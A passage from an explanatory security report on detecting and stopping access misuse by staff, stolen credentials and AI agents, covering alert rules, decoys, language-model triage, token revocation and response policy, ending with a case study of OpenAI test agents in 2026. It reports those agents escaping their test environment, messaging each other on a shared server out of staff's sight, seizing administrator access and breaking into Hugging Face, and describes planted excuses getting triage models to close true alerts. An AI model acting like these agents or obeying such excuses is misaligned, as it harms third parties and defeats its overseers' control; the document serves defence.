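- a token limited to web domains attempts to delete a database;
- somebody switches off logging;
- an engineer uses an emergency permission when there is no emergency;
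- a second person approves a sensitive request within seconds of receiving it.

Rules work from the first day, and an analyst can see immediately why an alert occurred. Kantchelian and colleagues say rules for specific known behaviour have excellent precision and recall. But attackers, internal systems and permissions change too quickly for anyone to write rules for everything.

General rules can also raise many false alarms. In Canale's simulation, a set of 29 general rules detected 73% of attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. A second set also used on-call schedules and records of company-owned devices, with learned exceptions for accounts that often triggered a rule harmlessly. It detected 60% of attacks and raised 62 false alarms a day.

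Exceptions to alert rules can hide attacks. If the backup account is exempt from a rule about bulk reads, someone who steals its credential can copy the whole database without triggering the rule. Each exception should cover one rule and one account, and expire unless somebody renews it.

Rules are weakest against attacks that their designers had not thought of. Canale's second rule set detected 85% of attacks of types that existed when it was tuned, but only 22% of attacks of ten types added later.

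### Decoy records and credentials

A decoy is a false record, file or credential that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. Suppose the organisation adds 10 invented customers to the 3,000 real ones in Ines's region and raises an alert when anyone opens one. If a thief copies m records at random, the chance of opening at least one decoy is about

1 − (1 − m/3,010)¹⁰

| Records copied | Chance of opening a decoy |
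|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 3% |
| 200 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 98% |

Decoys can therefore detect slow theft that a count of records misses. A thief who copied ten random records a day would have an even chance of opening a decoy within 20 working days. Decoys are almost useless against a thief who wants one particular contract. They are also weak against Ines herself, who knows her customers and wouldn't need to open a stranger's record. Peter Williams had good reason to access the software he stole, so he might never have come across a decoy.

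Decoy credentials are a good way to detect agents misusing access. If the token that the PocketOS agent found had been a decoy with no permissions, the agent's first attempt to use it would have raised an alert and deleted nothing. The alert wouldn't show whether an attacker had misdirected the agent or the agent had overreached on its own, but either would be worth investigating.

Using a decoy credential is much stronger evidence of misuse than reading the file that contains it. Backup programs, search tools and virus scanners read every file, and an agent asked to summarise a folder reads every file in it. Legitimate work can also involve opening the records of invented customers. If one had an overdue invoice, the reminder agent would open its record every day.

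There are few public figures on how often decoys cause false alarms in ordinary companies, so an organisation should measure its own rate. If it had 500 decoys and people accidentally touched each one once every five years, analysts would get about two false alerts a week. They would also have to keep the decoys out of sales totals and mailing lists without telling many people which records are false, since a decoy can't catch anyone who recognises it.

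### When combining signals helps

Suppose one detector flags half of the principals who misuse their access and 1% of the harmless ones. A second detector has the same error rates. If the organisation raises an alert only when both agree, the result depends on whether they make the same mistakes:

| Alert condition | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 1 | 70 | 1.4% |
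| Both, with independent errors | 0.5 | 0.7 | 42% |
| Both, when the second repeats 80% of the first's false alerts | 0.5 | 56 | 0.9% |

In the last row, the combination is worse than either detector alone because it loses half of the true alerts and keeps most of the false ones. This could happen with counts of records read and bytes received, since both rise at the end of a quarter. A login from an unfamiliar network and a read of an unusual file have fewer innocent causes in common, though both can happen when somebody changes jobs and gets a new laptop.

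Requiring two detectors to agree is only one way to combine them. Canale's simulated company kept a risk score for each person, device and service, and updated it after each signal:

new risk = 1 − (1 − old risk)(1 − w)

The weight w depends on how serious the signal is and how often its rule fires. If s is the seriousness and n the number of times the rule fires in a day, then

w = s / (1 + n/10)

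A signal with a seriousness of 0.8 has a weight of 0.2 if its rule fires 30 times a day, but nearly 0.8 if the rule almost never fires. The risk halves every six hours, so unrelated events from different weeks don't accumulate.

Reducing the weight of common signals made a large difference. With a limit of ten false alarms a day, adding up the signals found 2% of attacks. The risk formula found 10% with a weaker discount for common signals and 49% with the discount described above. Letting part of a signal's weight spread to connected accounts and devices also helped, mostly with attacks that crossed several systems. With the same signals and limit, it raised recall from 62% to 81% for those attacks, but only from 63% to 66% for attacks confined to one kind of system.

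The formula treats signals as independent, so duplicates can inflate the risk. Three measures of the same large download, each with a weight of 0.4, would give a risk of 1 − 0.6³, or 0.78, which is above Canale's alert threshold of 0.7 even though only one unusual thing had happened. Signals that usually fire together should therefore count as one.

### Triage by language models

Triage is the first look at an alert, to decide whether to close it or investigate it fully. A language model can do this in seconds, but if it closes a true alert, probably nobody will look at that alert again.

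Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, had GPT-4.1 triage 1,247 alerts using a searchable log. Of these alerts, 225 came from a simulated attack. They tried five common ways of organising the model's work, such as repeating the investigation and taking a vote, or having the model review its own answer. Every approach dismissed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts, and the simplest dismissed the fewest.

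The model often treated an empty search result as evidence that nothing was wrong, although it may have searched for the wrong thing. Reviewing its own work made the results worse. In one approach, the review corrected 16 decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong. The five approaches made different mistakes, so escalating every alert that any of them flagged would have caught 88.4% of the attack alerts, compared with 59.6% for the best single approach. It would also have sent analysts 143 of the 1,022 harmless alerts.

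Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which one model gathers evidence and commits to a verdict, a second challenges the verdict without seeing the first model's reasoning, and a third decides. Closing an alert requires stronger evidence than escalating it. The system missed only 3.1% of the attack alerts and escalated 12 harmless ones, at a cost of about 11 cents per alert. The debate may not account for most of the improvement, because on a sample of 300 alerts, the first model alone caught the same share of attacks as the full system, though with more false alarms.

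Those error rates probably wouldn't hold at the illustrative organisation, because all but five of the attack alerts came from two kinds of website scanning, which looks nothing like an employee reading files her job allows her to read. If they did hold, and a detector raised 100 false alerts and one true alert a day, analysts would be left with about one false alert a day and nearly every true one, for $11.

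Models did much better in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), where GPT-5 correctly classified 98% of the alerts in one set and Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified 96%. The models were newer, but the task was also easier. Tsegai and colleagues point out that this benchmark gives the model a selected recording of the relevant network traffic, so it doesn't have to find the evidence. The sets were also small. In a second set, Claude correctly identified 4 of 5 attacks and 27 of 30 false alarms.

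The evidence on time saved is weaker. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, lists one small study in which investigations took 37% less time and another in which reports took 58% less. It also mentions a randomised trial of Microsoft's Security Copilot that reported gains in speed and accuracy, but Microsoft was evaluating its own product and the trial was not blinded.

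Logs also contain text that an attacker can write, such as file names, commands and stated reasons for access requests. Canale tested whether such text could persuade a model to close a true alert. Direct instructions to the model rarely worked, but plausible excuses did, such as a claim that the activity was approved maintenance. The test used an automated attacker that saw each verdict and tried again. Among alerts that the smaller of two Gemini models had not already closed by mistake, the attacker got 22% closed on the first attempt and 56% within eight attempts. With the larger model, it got 17% closed on the first attempt, and more attempts didn't raise that share. Real attackers seldom see the verdict, so they would probably do worse, but an insider may already know which excuses sound normal.

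Limiting what the model can decide reduces this danger. When Canale let a model triage every alert, the model removed about 90% of the false alarms but also lost 31% to 44% of the attacks already detected. In a better design, ordinary software sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts, and the model could close others only when it reported high confidence. False alarms fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. The model lost none of the detected attacks in the first three simulations, but lost four across three more.

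An organisation could also check each excuse against a system that the caller can't edit. If a request cites a maintenance ticket, software can look up whether the ticket exists, who approved it and which machines it covers.

### Testing with staged misuse

An organisation can learn from ordinary alerts how many false alarms a detector raises, but not how much misuse it misses. Random audits would find too few cases to measure this. If two of 7,000 principals misuse their access each day, auditing one principal at random each day would find a case about once in ten years. The organisation therefore has to stage misuse itself and check how much of it the detector misses.

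To test its detection, an organization might ask volunteers to look for files outside their work, and give a test agent a document containing a harmless planted instruction. Each agent test should be repeated many times because agents vary from run to run. The analysts shouldn't know when tests will happen, but a supervisor should, so that nobody suspends a volunteer or calls the police. Engineers must also keep the staged activity out of the data used to build the baseline.

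Some tests should use kinds of misuse that nobody considered while tuning the detector. Canale's complete system found 88% of familiar types of attack but only 17% of unfamiliar ones, so a test with only familiar attacks would have greatly overstated its detection rate.

Suppose the organisation stages 20 cases over 20 working days, and its analysts investigate 200 alerts:

| Cause of the alert | Alerts |
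|---|---|
| Staged misuse, one alert for each case detected | 12 |
| Real misuse | 3 |
| Mistakes and broken procedures | 45 |
| Harmless work | 140 |

The detector found 12 of the 20 staged cases, a recall of 60%. With so few cases, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. Of the 188 alerts not caused by staged cases, 48 (26%) were worth investigating, but only 1.6% were misuse. Counting the staged cases as misuse would raise that last figure to 7.5%, overstating the detector's precision nearly fivefold.

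Time to detection should run from the first harmful call until an analyst recognises the misuse. If the detector raises an alert at 18:15 and nobody reads it until 09:00 the next morning, that adds nearly 15 hours. The average should account for missed attacks, because leaving them out makes a detector that finds only the easiest attacks look fast. According to Lei He, Microsoft's requirements for Office 365 included alerts within 15 minutes and at least one simulated attack a day. An alert within 15 minutes would be quick enough to interrupt most slow theft, but not a deletion that takes nine seconds.

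Lei He reports that 16 of the Office 365 detector's 18 alerts in the latest month were true positives. The team counted an alert as a true positive if the behaviour really was unusual, and Lei He warns in the slides that unusual doesn't mean malicious. The types listed are authorised attack tests, emergency access or audits, breaches of procedure, poor practice and one-off experiments. These alerts may well have been worth reading, but none of the listed types is a malicious insider, so the 16 out of 18 figure doesn't measure how well the detector would catch one.

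## Stopping a suspicious caller quickly

The damage from a data theft or a runaway agent grows until the caller loses access. The time this takes has three parts: detection, which ends with an alert; decision, which ends when a person or program chooses to stop the caller; and enforcement, which ends when the caller's requests fail.

### How many records a caller can read

Suppose a caller reads r records a second. Let D be the time to detect it, H the time to decide, V the delay before a revocation reaches the API, and L the remaining life of the caller's token. Then

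records read = r × (D + H + min(V, L))

The last term is the smaller of V and L because access ends when the revocation reaches the API or when the token expires, whichever comes first. The formula assumes that the login service stops renewing the token at the moment of the decision, since otherwise the caller can keep getting new tokens.

Suppose planted text has misdirected one of the organisation's agents, and the agent is now reading five customer records a second. A detector raises an alert after two minutes, and an analyst takes ten more to decide. In the worst case, the agent renewed its token just before the decision.

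| Arrangement | Detection | Decision | Until access ends | Records read, at most | With a limit of one record a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60-minute token, no revocation | 2 minutes | 10 minutes | 60 minutes | 21,600 | 4,320 |
| 5-minute token, no revocation | 2 minutes | 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 5,100 | 1,020 |
| Automatic suspension | 2 minutes | None | 10 seconds | 650 | 130 |

Shortening the token's life from 60 minutes to 5 removes most of the exposure, but shortening it further gains little. With a one-minute token, the agent could still read 3,900 records, because it reads 3,000 while the analyst is deciding, and only a faster decision would reduce that 3,000.

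A rate limit slows a caller from the first harmful call, before anyone notices a problem. The agent that drafts Ines's payment reminders makes about 100 calls in two minutes, so a limit of one record a second would barely affect it. The limit has to cover all calls in a run, including those from subagents.

The last column of the table assumes that detection still takes two minutes. If the detector raises an alert only after 600 reads, the slower agent will take ten minutes to trigger it, and automatic suspension will stop it at 610 records instead of 130. A cap on the total number of records per run avoids this problem. With a cap of 200, the agent would stop there even if nobody was monitoring it.

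Rate limits matter most against automated abuse. In "LLMjacking", attackers use stolen credentials to run language models at the victim's expense. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) describes one such campaign that made nearly 200,000 API requests in two minutes. A limit of one request per second would have allowed each stolen credential 120 requests in that time. Rate limits can't stop a single destructive call, such as the PocketOS deletion.

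### How fast attackers move

Some published figures make a ten-minute decision look far too slow. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which summarises investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident response business, describes criminal groups that break into a company and hand their access to another group. The median time between the break-in and the hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, largely because the first group now often installs the second group's software during the break-in.

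Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that the hand-off occurred in only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations. The hand-off also marks the start of the second group's work, so the figure doesn't mean that a typical attacker steals data within 22 seconds.

Breakout time, the period between an attacker's first access and the move to another system, is a better guide. CrowdStrike's *Global Threat Report* (2026) puts the average for criminal attacks in 2025 at 29 minutes and the fastest at 27 seconds. In one intrusion, data theft began within four minutes of first access, according to CrowdStrike findings reported in SecurityBrief US's *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (2026). An organisation that needed twelve minutes to detect and decide would beat the average breakout time, but in that intrusion the attacker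 would have had at least eight minutes to steal data. These figures come from CrowdStrike's own cases, and the company sells faster response.

A fast response helps most against stolen credentials and agents. It helps less against insiders, who start with the access they want and don't need to break out. Kutscher reports a median of 14 days between an intrusion and its discovery, and 122 days for cases involving North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs under false identities. If an organisation takes four months to notice a dishonest employee, suspending the account ten minutes sooner makes little difference.

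Kutscher advises security teams to treat routine malware alerts as urgent, since a hand-off may follow within seconds. But most alerts are false, so an organisation can act quickly on all of them only if the first response does little harm to innocent callers.

### Graded responses

A suspended caller keeps its credentials, but the gateway and login service refuse its requests until an administrator lifts the suspension. Revocation permanently disables a credential, so the caller needs a new one to regain access.

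| Response | For people | For agents | Cost if the alert is false | Without human approval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra logging | Yes, for a limited time | Yes | Storage, and less privacy for staff | Yes, within privacy rules |
| Slower rate | Yes | Yes | Work takes longer | Yes |
| Fresh authentication | Yes | No; ask the owner instead | A few seconds | Yes |
| Narrower permissions | For exports and administrator rights | Yes, down to the current task | Some tasks fail | Yes |
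| Suspension | On strong evidence | Yes | A person can't work; an agent finishes late | For most agents; for people, only on evidence such as use of a decoy credential |
| Revocation | If somebody else may hold the credential | If the credential may have leaked | A new login, or the replacement of a key | For short-lived tokens, but not for lasting keys |
| Isolation of the machine | For a laptop with malware | For a server where the agent ran code | Stops everything else on the machine | Only if the machine runs nothing but that agent |

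Making a hijacked agent authenticate again is useless, because it would still qualify for its certificate. Asking the agent's owner works better, as long as the question describes the suspicious calls.

The table treats people and agents differently because of false alerts. In the earlier example of scoring principals, analysts received 35 false alerts for every true one. If software suspended each suspect for ten minutes, it would cause about six hours of needless interruptions for each real case. Hardly anyone would notice if these were spread over agents that draft reminders and sort tickets. If the suspects were staff, the software would lock out 35 innocent people, some in the middle of a call with a customer.

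Agents may also cause more of the alerts. Expert Insights' *AI Agents Now Trigger Risky Endpoint Behavior At 2.5 Times The Rate* (2026) reports that agents triggered detection leads at 2.5 times the human rate in CrowdStrike's monitoring of customers' systems in the first quarter of 2026. A lead is a reason to investigate, and the activity behind it may be harmless, so the figure is a better measure of analysts' workload than of how dangerous agents are.

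Stopping an agent at an arbitrary point could leave a mess if it is halfway through moving a database or paying 300 suppliers. The agent's owner should mark safe stopping points in advance and decide whether interrupting the job would be worse than allowing a few more minutes of suspicious activity.

An attacker can also use automatic suspension to disrupt an organisation's work. For example, anyone who can make the payroll agent look suspicious can stop people from being paid. A cap of, say, 20 automatic suspensions an hour would limit the disruption, but if 60 agents that share a model all obeyed the same planted instruction, the cap would leave 40 of them running. When the organisation reaches the cap, its software should slow the remaining suspicious callers and page a person.

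*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), revision 3 of NIST's standard guide to handling incidents (SP 800-61), similarly suggests configuring security tools to perform some containment automatically, such as halting an infected container, while letting staff choose other measures manually. It also suggests deciding how long each measure should last. An emergency measure might have to be removed within hours and a temporary one within two weeks. An expiry date would prevent a forgotten rate limit from slowing an innocent agent indefinitely.

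### Stopping everything an agent started

Pausing an agent is cheap, but it may not stop the activity. If the misdirected agent had started three subagents that each read five records a second, and an analyst suspended only the parent, the subagents could read another 54,000 records before their 60-minute tokens expired. To stop run 512 of the reminder agent completely, the security team would need to do the following:

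1. Block run 512 at the gateway and the login service, so that it can neither make calls nor obtain tokens.
2. Block every token whose delegation chain includes run 512, including those that subagents have already obtained by exchange.
3. Replace every key or password that the run read, and remove any accounts, keys or permissions that it created.
4. Cancel the jobs it scheduled, including those on outside services, and clear any requests waiting in a queue.
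5. Look for instructions that it left for other agents in files, tickets or shared notes.

The order matters because a parent agent that can still obtain tokens can replace its subagents as fast as an analyst stops them. Software can carry out the first two steps within seconds if the tokens list every actor. The remaining steps require the log, and an investigator may take hours to complete them. For example, when OpenAI cleaned up after its agents in early July 2026, it found that they had created a lasting user account on an internal server.

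### Getting a revocation to other services

The login service records a revocation immediately, but APIs may continue to accept the revoked tokens, because most of them use self-contained tokens that they check without contacting the login service. According to *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), a study of Microsoft's login service by the security company ERNW, disabling an account and ending its sessions prevents only the renewal of tokens unless there is an additional signal. A thief who already holds an access token can use it for up to 90 more minutes.

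OAuth has two standard tools for this problem. Token revocation lets a program send the login service a request to cancel a token, but as ERNW points out, this doesn't notify the APIs. Token introspection lets an API check with the login service whether a token is still valid. An API that checks on every call detects a revocation immediately.

Entra ID, Microsoft's login service, supports neither. Microsoft says this is because a query for every API call would be too expensive at its scale. The illustrative organisation would average about 116 queries a second, a modest load. Each API could also reuse an answer for 30 seconds, which would cut the load but delay a revocation by up to 30 seconds. The main drawback is that if the login service failed, API calls would soon start to fail too.

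In a third approach, the login service notifies the APIs when something changes. The OpenID Foundation (2025) approved three final specifications for this in September. The Shared Signals Framework defines how one system sends security events to another. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines events about sessions, such as when a session ends or a credential changes. Risk Incident Sharing and Coordination (RISC) defines events about whole accounts, such as when an administrator disables one.

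If Ines's employer revokes her sessions, the login service sends a signed event to each subscribed service. A service that acts on the event then refuses her unexpired tokens. The specifications don't guarantee that a service will act on an event, or how soon, so buyers have to ask vendors about both.

Companies first tested their products against the final framework and CAEP at a conference in October 2025, according to the OpenID Foundation's *Top firms test interoperability of final SSF and CAEP* (2025). The CAEP Interoperability Profile, which should make it easier for different vendors' products to work together, isn't final yet. Its public review began in July 2026 and led to enough changes that the working group decided in September to start again, according to the OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026).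 The new reviews will take at least 75 days, followed by a two-week vote, so the profile can't be approved before mid-December 2026.

The organisation can stop its own agents without waiting for any of this. If every call passes through a gateway, an administrator can add the run number to a list of blocked callers there, and the calls will stop within seconds. This also works for an outside service that doesn't support revocation, as long as the gateway holds that service's key and the agent doesn't.

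### Microsoft's continuous access evaluation

The best-documented system of this kind is Microsoft's continuous access evaluation (CAE), which is based on CAEP. When an administrator disables an account, resets its password or ends its sessions, Entra ID notifies services such as Exchange, SharePoint and Teams. These services then reject the user's unexpired tokens with error 401 and a "claim challenge". The challenge makes a compatible program discard the token and request a new one from Entra ID, which requires a new login.

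Microsoft documents the delays, and ERNW measured some of them:

| Event | Microsoft's documentation | ERNW's measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Account disabled, password reset or sessions ended | Near real time, but up to 15 minutes | Mostly 10 to 40 seconds for SharePoint and Teams; often up to 5 minutes for Exchange |
| User classed as high risk | Near real time, but up to 15 minutes | Often 2 to 5 minutes |
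| Call from a network that a policy forbids | Instant | 0 seconds |
| Change to an access policy or group | Up to one day | Not measured |

ERNW took only three measurements for each service and event, and checked every 10 seconds, so its figures are rough and don't guarantee a speed. They are still useful for the exposure calculation. The agent that reads five records a second would get 3,800 records in total if the signal took 40 seconds after the analyst's decision, and 8,100 if it took 15 minutes.

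CAE's limited coverage is a bigger weakness than its speed. ERNW obtained readable tokens for 740 of Microsoft's own services and found that 33 of them (4.5%) supported CAE. Azure Key Vault, which stores other programs' secrets, was not among the 33. Other companies can't add direct CAE support to their own services. Microsoft also acknowledges that CAE doesn't cover guest accounts, which many organisations give to contractors.

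Even a supported service may receive an ordinary token, because the calling program chooses which kind to request. Someone who steals an unbound refresh token can therefore request tokens that the signals don't affect.

Microsoft lets CAE tokens last up to 28 hours instead of 60 to 90 minutes, because a token's lifetime matters less when the service can reject it at any time. This reasoning holds only if every kind of misuse triggers a signal. A thief who triggers none of the listed events could keep access for more than a day. In ERNW's test, only 7 of the 33 services issued such long-lived tokens. An administrator can restore the usual 60 to 90 minutes by setting any limit on how long users may go without logging in again.

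Continuous access evaluation (CAE), Microsoft's revocation system, covers programs less fully than people. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, it covers programs only when they call Microsoft Graph, the API for Microsoft's office services, and only if their developers opt in. It excludes managed identities, the identities that Microsoft's cloud issues to the programs it runs. An organisation that follows good advice on authenticating agents may therefore have agents that CAE doesn't cover.

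Programs covered by continuous access evaluation (CAE) can receive tokens that last 24 hours, according to Microsoft's page on risky workload identities. If no revocation signal arrived, an agent with such a token could read 435,600 records in the worked example, about 20 times as many as with a 60-minute token. Before relying on CAE for an agent, an administrator should suspend a test agent and measure how long its calls keep working.

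### OpenAI's rules for responders

A fast revocation signal doesn't help while staff are still deciding whether to send it. To address this delay, OpenAI has connected a notification system to software that monitors its models' written reasoning and tool use, according to its August 2026 technical report on the intrusion into Hugging Face. The company aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity is detected.

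At OpenAI, the most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour, and those staff may end the experiment immediately. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company said it was also building software to end an evaluation if nobody answers the page, and tools to stop evaluations across the company by type of agent, workload or task.

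The new rule requires a pause when the evidence is unclear, whereas ordinary practice lets an activity continue until somebody shows that it is harmful. On 27 June, for example, OpenAI's on-call staff had linked suspicious network activity to an evaluation and advised that stopping the run wasn't required. A pause is easy to justify for a research evaluation, which staff can restart later with the loss of some computing time. It would be much harder to justify for Ines, who could lose a day's work because nobody could prove her innocent.

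The time limits are too long to prevent the theft of records. If the notification took 30 minutes and the decision another 30, an agent reading five records a second could read 18,000 before the pause began. An organisation with customer data could keep OpenAI's principle but have software pause the agent immediately, before an analyst reviewed the alert. The agent would stay paused unless the analyst showed that the alert was false.

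### Who may order a stop

Nelson and colleagues recommend a written policy that names the roles with authority to disconnect or shut down systems. They note that senior leaders may keep the decision on high-impact measures such as closing a critical service. For the illustrative organisation, the policy might look like this:

| Action | Who may order it | Who may reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend one agent run | Software, any analyst or the agent's owner | An analyst |
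| Suspend every agent that uses one program or model | The analyst on duty | The head of security |
| Suspend an employee | The analyst on duty, for up to an hour; then the head of security | The head of security |
| Shut down the customer database | The senior manager on call, or the analyst on duty if nobody answers within ten minutes | The senior manager and the database's owner |

Stopping a caller should require less authority than restarting it, because a wrong stop usually does less harm than a wrong restart. Analysts will hesitate to order a stop if they expect punishment for every false alarm, so the policy should protect anyone who orders one in good faith.

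An employee's manager shouldn't be able to veto a suspension, and may need to be kept uninformed at first in case the manager is involved. Nelson and colleagues recommend notifying human resources once malicious insider activity has occurred, and consulting lawyers if the case might end in court. OpenAI plans to specify who may pause activity, isolate systems, notify affected outsiders and approve a restart.

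### Preserving evidence

Deleting the environment an agent runs in is often the quickest way to stop it, but this also destroys the best evidence. A short-lived container may hold the only copy of the text that misdirected the agent. The gateway should therefore block the agent's calls first to stop the theft, and the platform should then freeze the container and copy its memory and files. If the agent kept working during five minutes of copying, it could read another 1,500 records.

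Nelson and colleagues recommend recording every action taken during an investigation, restricting access to those records and protecting them from alteration. Not every case needs formal tracking of who has handled each piece of evidence, but the team should consider early on whether a prosecution is possible. It should also suspend the automatic deletion of any logs that might matter. Kutscher warns that some intruders go undetected for nearly 400 days, while organisations usually keep logs for 90.

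Investigators sometimes want to let an attacker continue so that they can learn more. They can redirect the attacker to a sandbox, an isolated copy of a system, and observe the attacker there. Nelson and colleagues advise consulting the legal department first, and caution that the attacker may gain further access before being stopped.

### Restoring access

After a false alert, the main concern is to restore access quickly, but this can take longer than the suspension itself. Microsoft warns that after an administrator disables and re-enables an account, SharePoint and Teams typically take 15 minutes to recognise the change and Exchange takes 35 to 40. If an analyst disabled Ines's account at 09:20 and cleared her at 09:32, she might not get her email back until after 10:00. Ending her sessions instead would disrupt her less, because she could log in again with her passkey straight away,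 and it would still lock out a thief who had only a stolen token.

After a real incident, the team first has to remove the cause. Nelson and colleagues recommend checking backups before using them, checking restored systems for signs of compromise, and fixing the root causes before the systems return to use. For a misdirected agent, fixing the root cause includes deleting the planted text. Otherwise, an agent restarted with new credentials will read the same page again and may obey the same instruction.

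The agent should also start a fresh run without its saved notes and working text, which may still contain the instruction. If 60 agents were involved, the team could restart six with narrower permissions and a low rate limit, watch them for a day, and then restart the rest. Analysts should exclude the incident's calls from the behavioural baseline.

The administrator doesn't always have to restore full access. For example, if the investigation found that the agent never needed to read payment histories, the administrator can leave that permission out. Nelson and colleagues also recommend a written report on the incident, the response and the lessons, but they advise sharing lessons as soon as staff identify them instead of waiting for recovery to finish.

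### Rehearsing the stop

Few organisations know how long a revocation takes to work (V), because the delay differs between services. They can measure it for each service by rehearsing a stop. An organisation could run a test agent with three subagents, a scheduled job and a saved key, all reading invented records from every service that real agents use. At 14:00 an analyst orders a stop, and the team then searches each service's log for the last successful call.

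Suppose the last calls came at 14:00:08 in the customer database, 14:04 in the email system and 14:52 in an outside file-sharing service, and the scheduled job started again at 02:00 the next morning. The team would then know three things that a diagram of the system would not have shown: that it can suspend access to the database within ten seconds, that the file-sharing service probably accepts tokens until they expire, and that nobody had cancelled the job.

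Nelson and colleagues recommend testing procedures periodically to check that they are accurate and to train new staff. They also recommend having a procedure ready for urgent tasks such as rebuilding the main login system, which nearly every other recovery depends on. At least one rehearsal should take place at night with the usual decision-maker unavailable, and each should continue until the test agent is working again.

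## A worked case: OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, May to July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the AI hosting company Hugging Face, without being instructed to. OpenAI was dealing with insiders that exceeded their task, while Hugging Face was dealing with outsiders using its users' credentials. Both companies and independent researchers have published accounts, so readers can compare what the agents did with what each company noticed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, which has updates up to September 2026, still calls this the most severe activity of its kind that the company has identified from its models.

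### One credential for many agents

Most of the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to attack a program through a particular weakness. According to OpenAI's technical report, each run had its own container with no direct route to the internet. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that stop its public models from carrying out cyberattacks, to measure the models' full ability.

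The containers shared one service, an internal package server that ran Artifactory. OpenAI provided it because agents sometimes need to install software. By design, many workloads used the same credential for this server, so the credential didn't show which agent had sent a request. OpenAI lists poor attribution of a model's network activity among the risks it had designed the environment to reduce.

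OpenAI calls the credential a "reader" credential, but an agent could also use it to leave text on the server for others to find. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the server didn't keep different users' activity apart. An agent could therefore see that other agents were installing packages at the same time.

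Some tasks gave agents a reason to look around. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had solved, some of which may be impossible. These 198 made up 22% of all tasks but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the discussion when they had more time to reason.

### From the first message to the restart

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
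|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left a first message on the package server | Nothing reported |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the server | An internal team noticed at about this time |
| 26–27 June | Became administrators of the server and scanned the network | Investigated an alert and let the run continue |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Found the compromise and took the server offline |
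| 7 July | Started new test runs | Resumed cyber evaluations |
| 8 July | Reached the internet and set up a new message board | Nothing reported |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Nothing reported |
| 19 July | Took over more of OpenAI's own systems | Investigated an alert and began stopping the runs |
| 20 July | Lost their access as staff shut the runs down | Connected the activity to Hugging Face |

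The first message was a harmless note that an agent in a training run left on the server, asking for a file it couldn't reach. Other agents found such notes the next day and began to write their own. The shared credential allowed this, so they didn't need to break in. By 26 May, agents had also found a weakness in the server that gave them internet access. An internal team saw both the messages and the forbidden access, which is why Metz and Stone write in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the company knew of the problem by late May. OpenAI doesn't explain in its report what the team did with this knowledge.

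The alert of 27 June was for a port sweep, in which a caller tries many network connections to see which ones answer. The responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and recognised that agents were using the package server both as a message board and as a route into the network. They advised that stopping the run wasn't necessary. The evening before the alert, agents had obtained an administrator token for the server and created two administrator accounts. The agents kept this access for almost nine days.

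The agents used the server so heavily that it became unavailable late on 4 July, which led staff to investigate and find an account that nobody had authorised. They took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. Over the next day they built a replacement server, removed the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the weakness that had given the agents administrator access.

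However, removing a shared credential doesn't give its users individual identities. OpenAI doesn't report issuing a separate credential to each agent, and on 9 July the rebuilt server issued anonymous tokens valid for a year, so the agents may have gone from sharing an identity to having none.

On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed, but they were an early sign that the repair hadn't changed the agents' behaviour. Cyber evaluations resumed the next day, and agents reached the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July (all times here are in UTC). By then, some of the agents ran on a model that had been in training while the first message board and the internet access were available.

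### The intrusion into Hugging Face

On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. They belonged to ordinary users, who had presumably exposed them by accident. Early the next morning, an agent uploaded a malicious dataset, and Hugging Face's processing system returned secrets from one of its machines. By the afternoon, agents were running commands inside the company's systems.

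In less than 13 hours, the agents went from controlling one process to having administrative access across several groups of machines. By 13 July they had run code in 41 of the processes that handle datasets, downloaded four private code repositories, and collected credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts and internal messaging. OpenAI found no evidence that its own customers' data was affected.

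Hugging Face reconstructed the attack in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), a technical timeline that it published on 27 July. Its interactive replay, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, counts 17,613 actions between 9 and 13 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the number for each day:

| Day | Actions |
|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July | 3,779 |
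| Friday 10 July | 1,135 |
| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 |
| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 |
| Monday 13 July | 1,130 |

Even Saturday's actions would have increased the illustrative organisation's daily API calls by less than 0.1%, so the total volume would have looked normal. A detector would have had to check who was calling and what they were calling.

Much of the earliest activity also took place where Hugging Face couldn't see it. The agents first took control of another organisation's test application on a cloud service and used it as a base. They spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's own infrastructure, according to the opening of the timeline, which skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

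### How Hugging Face detected and analysed the attack

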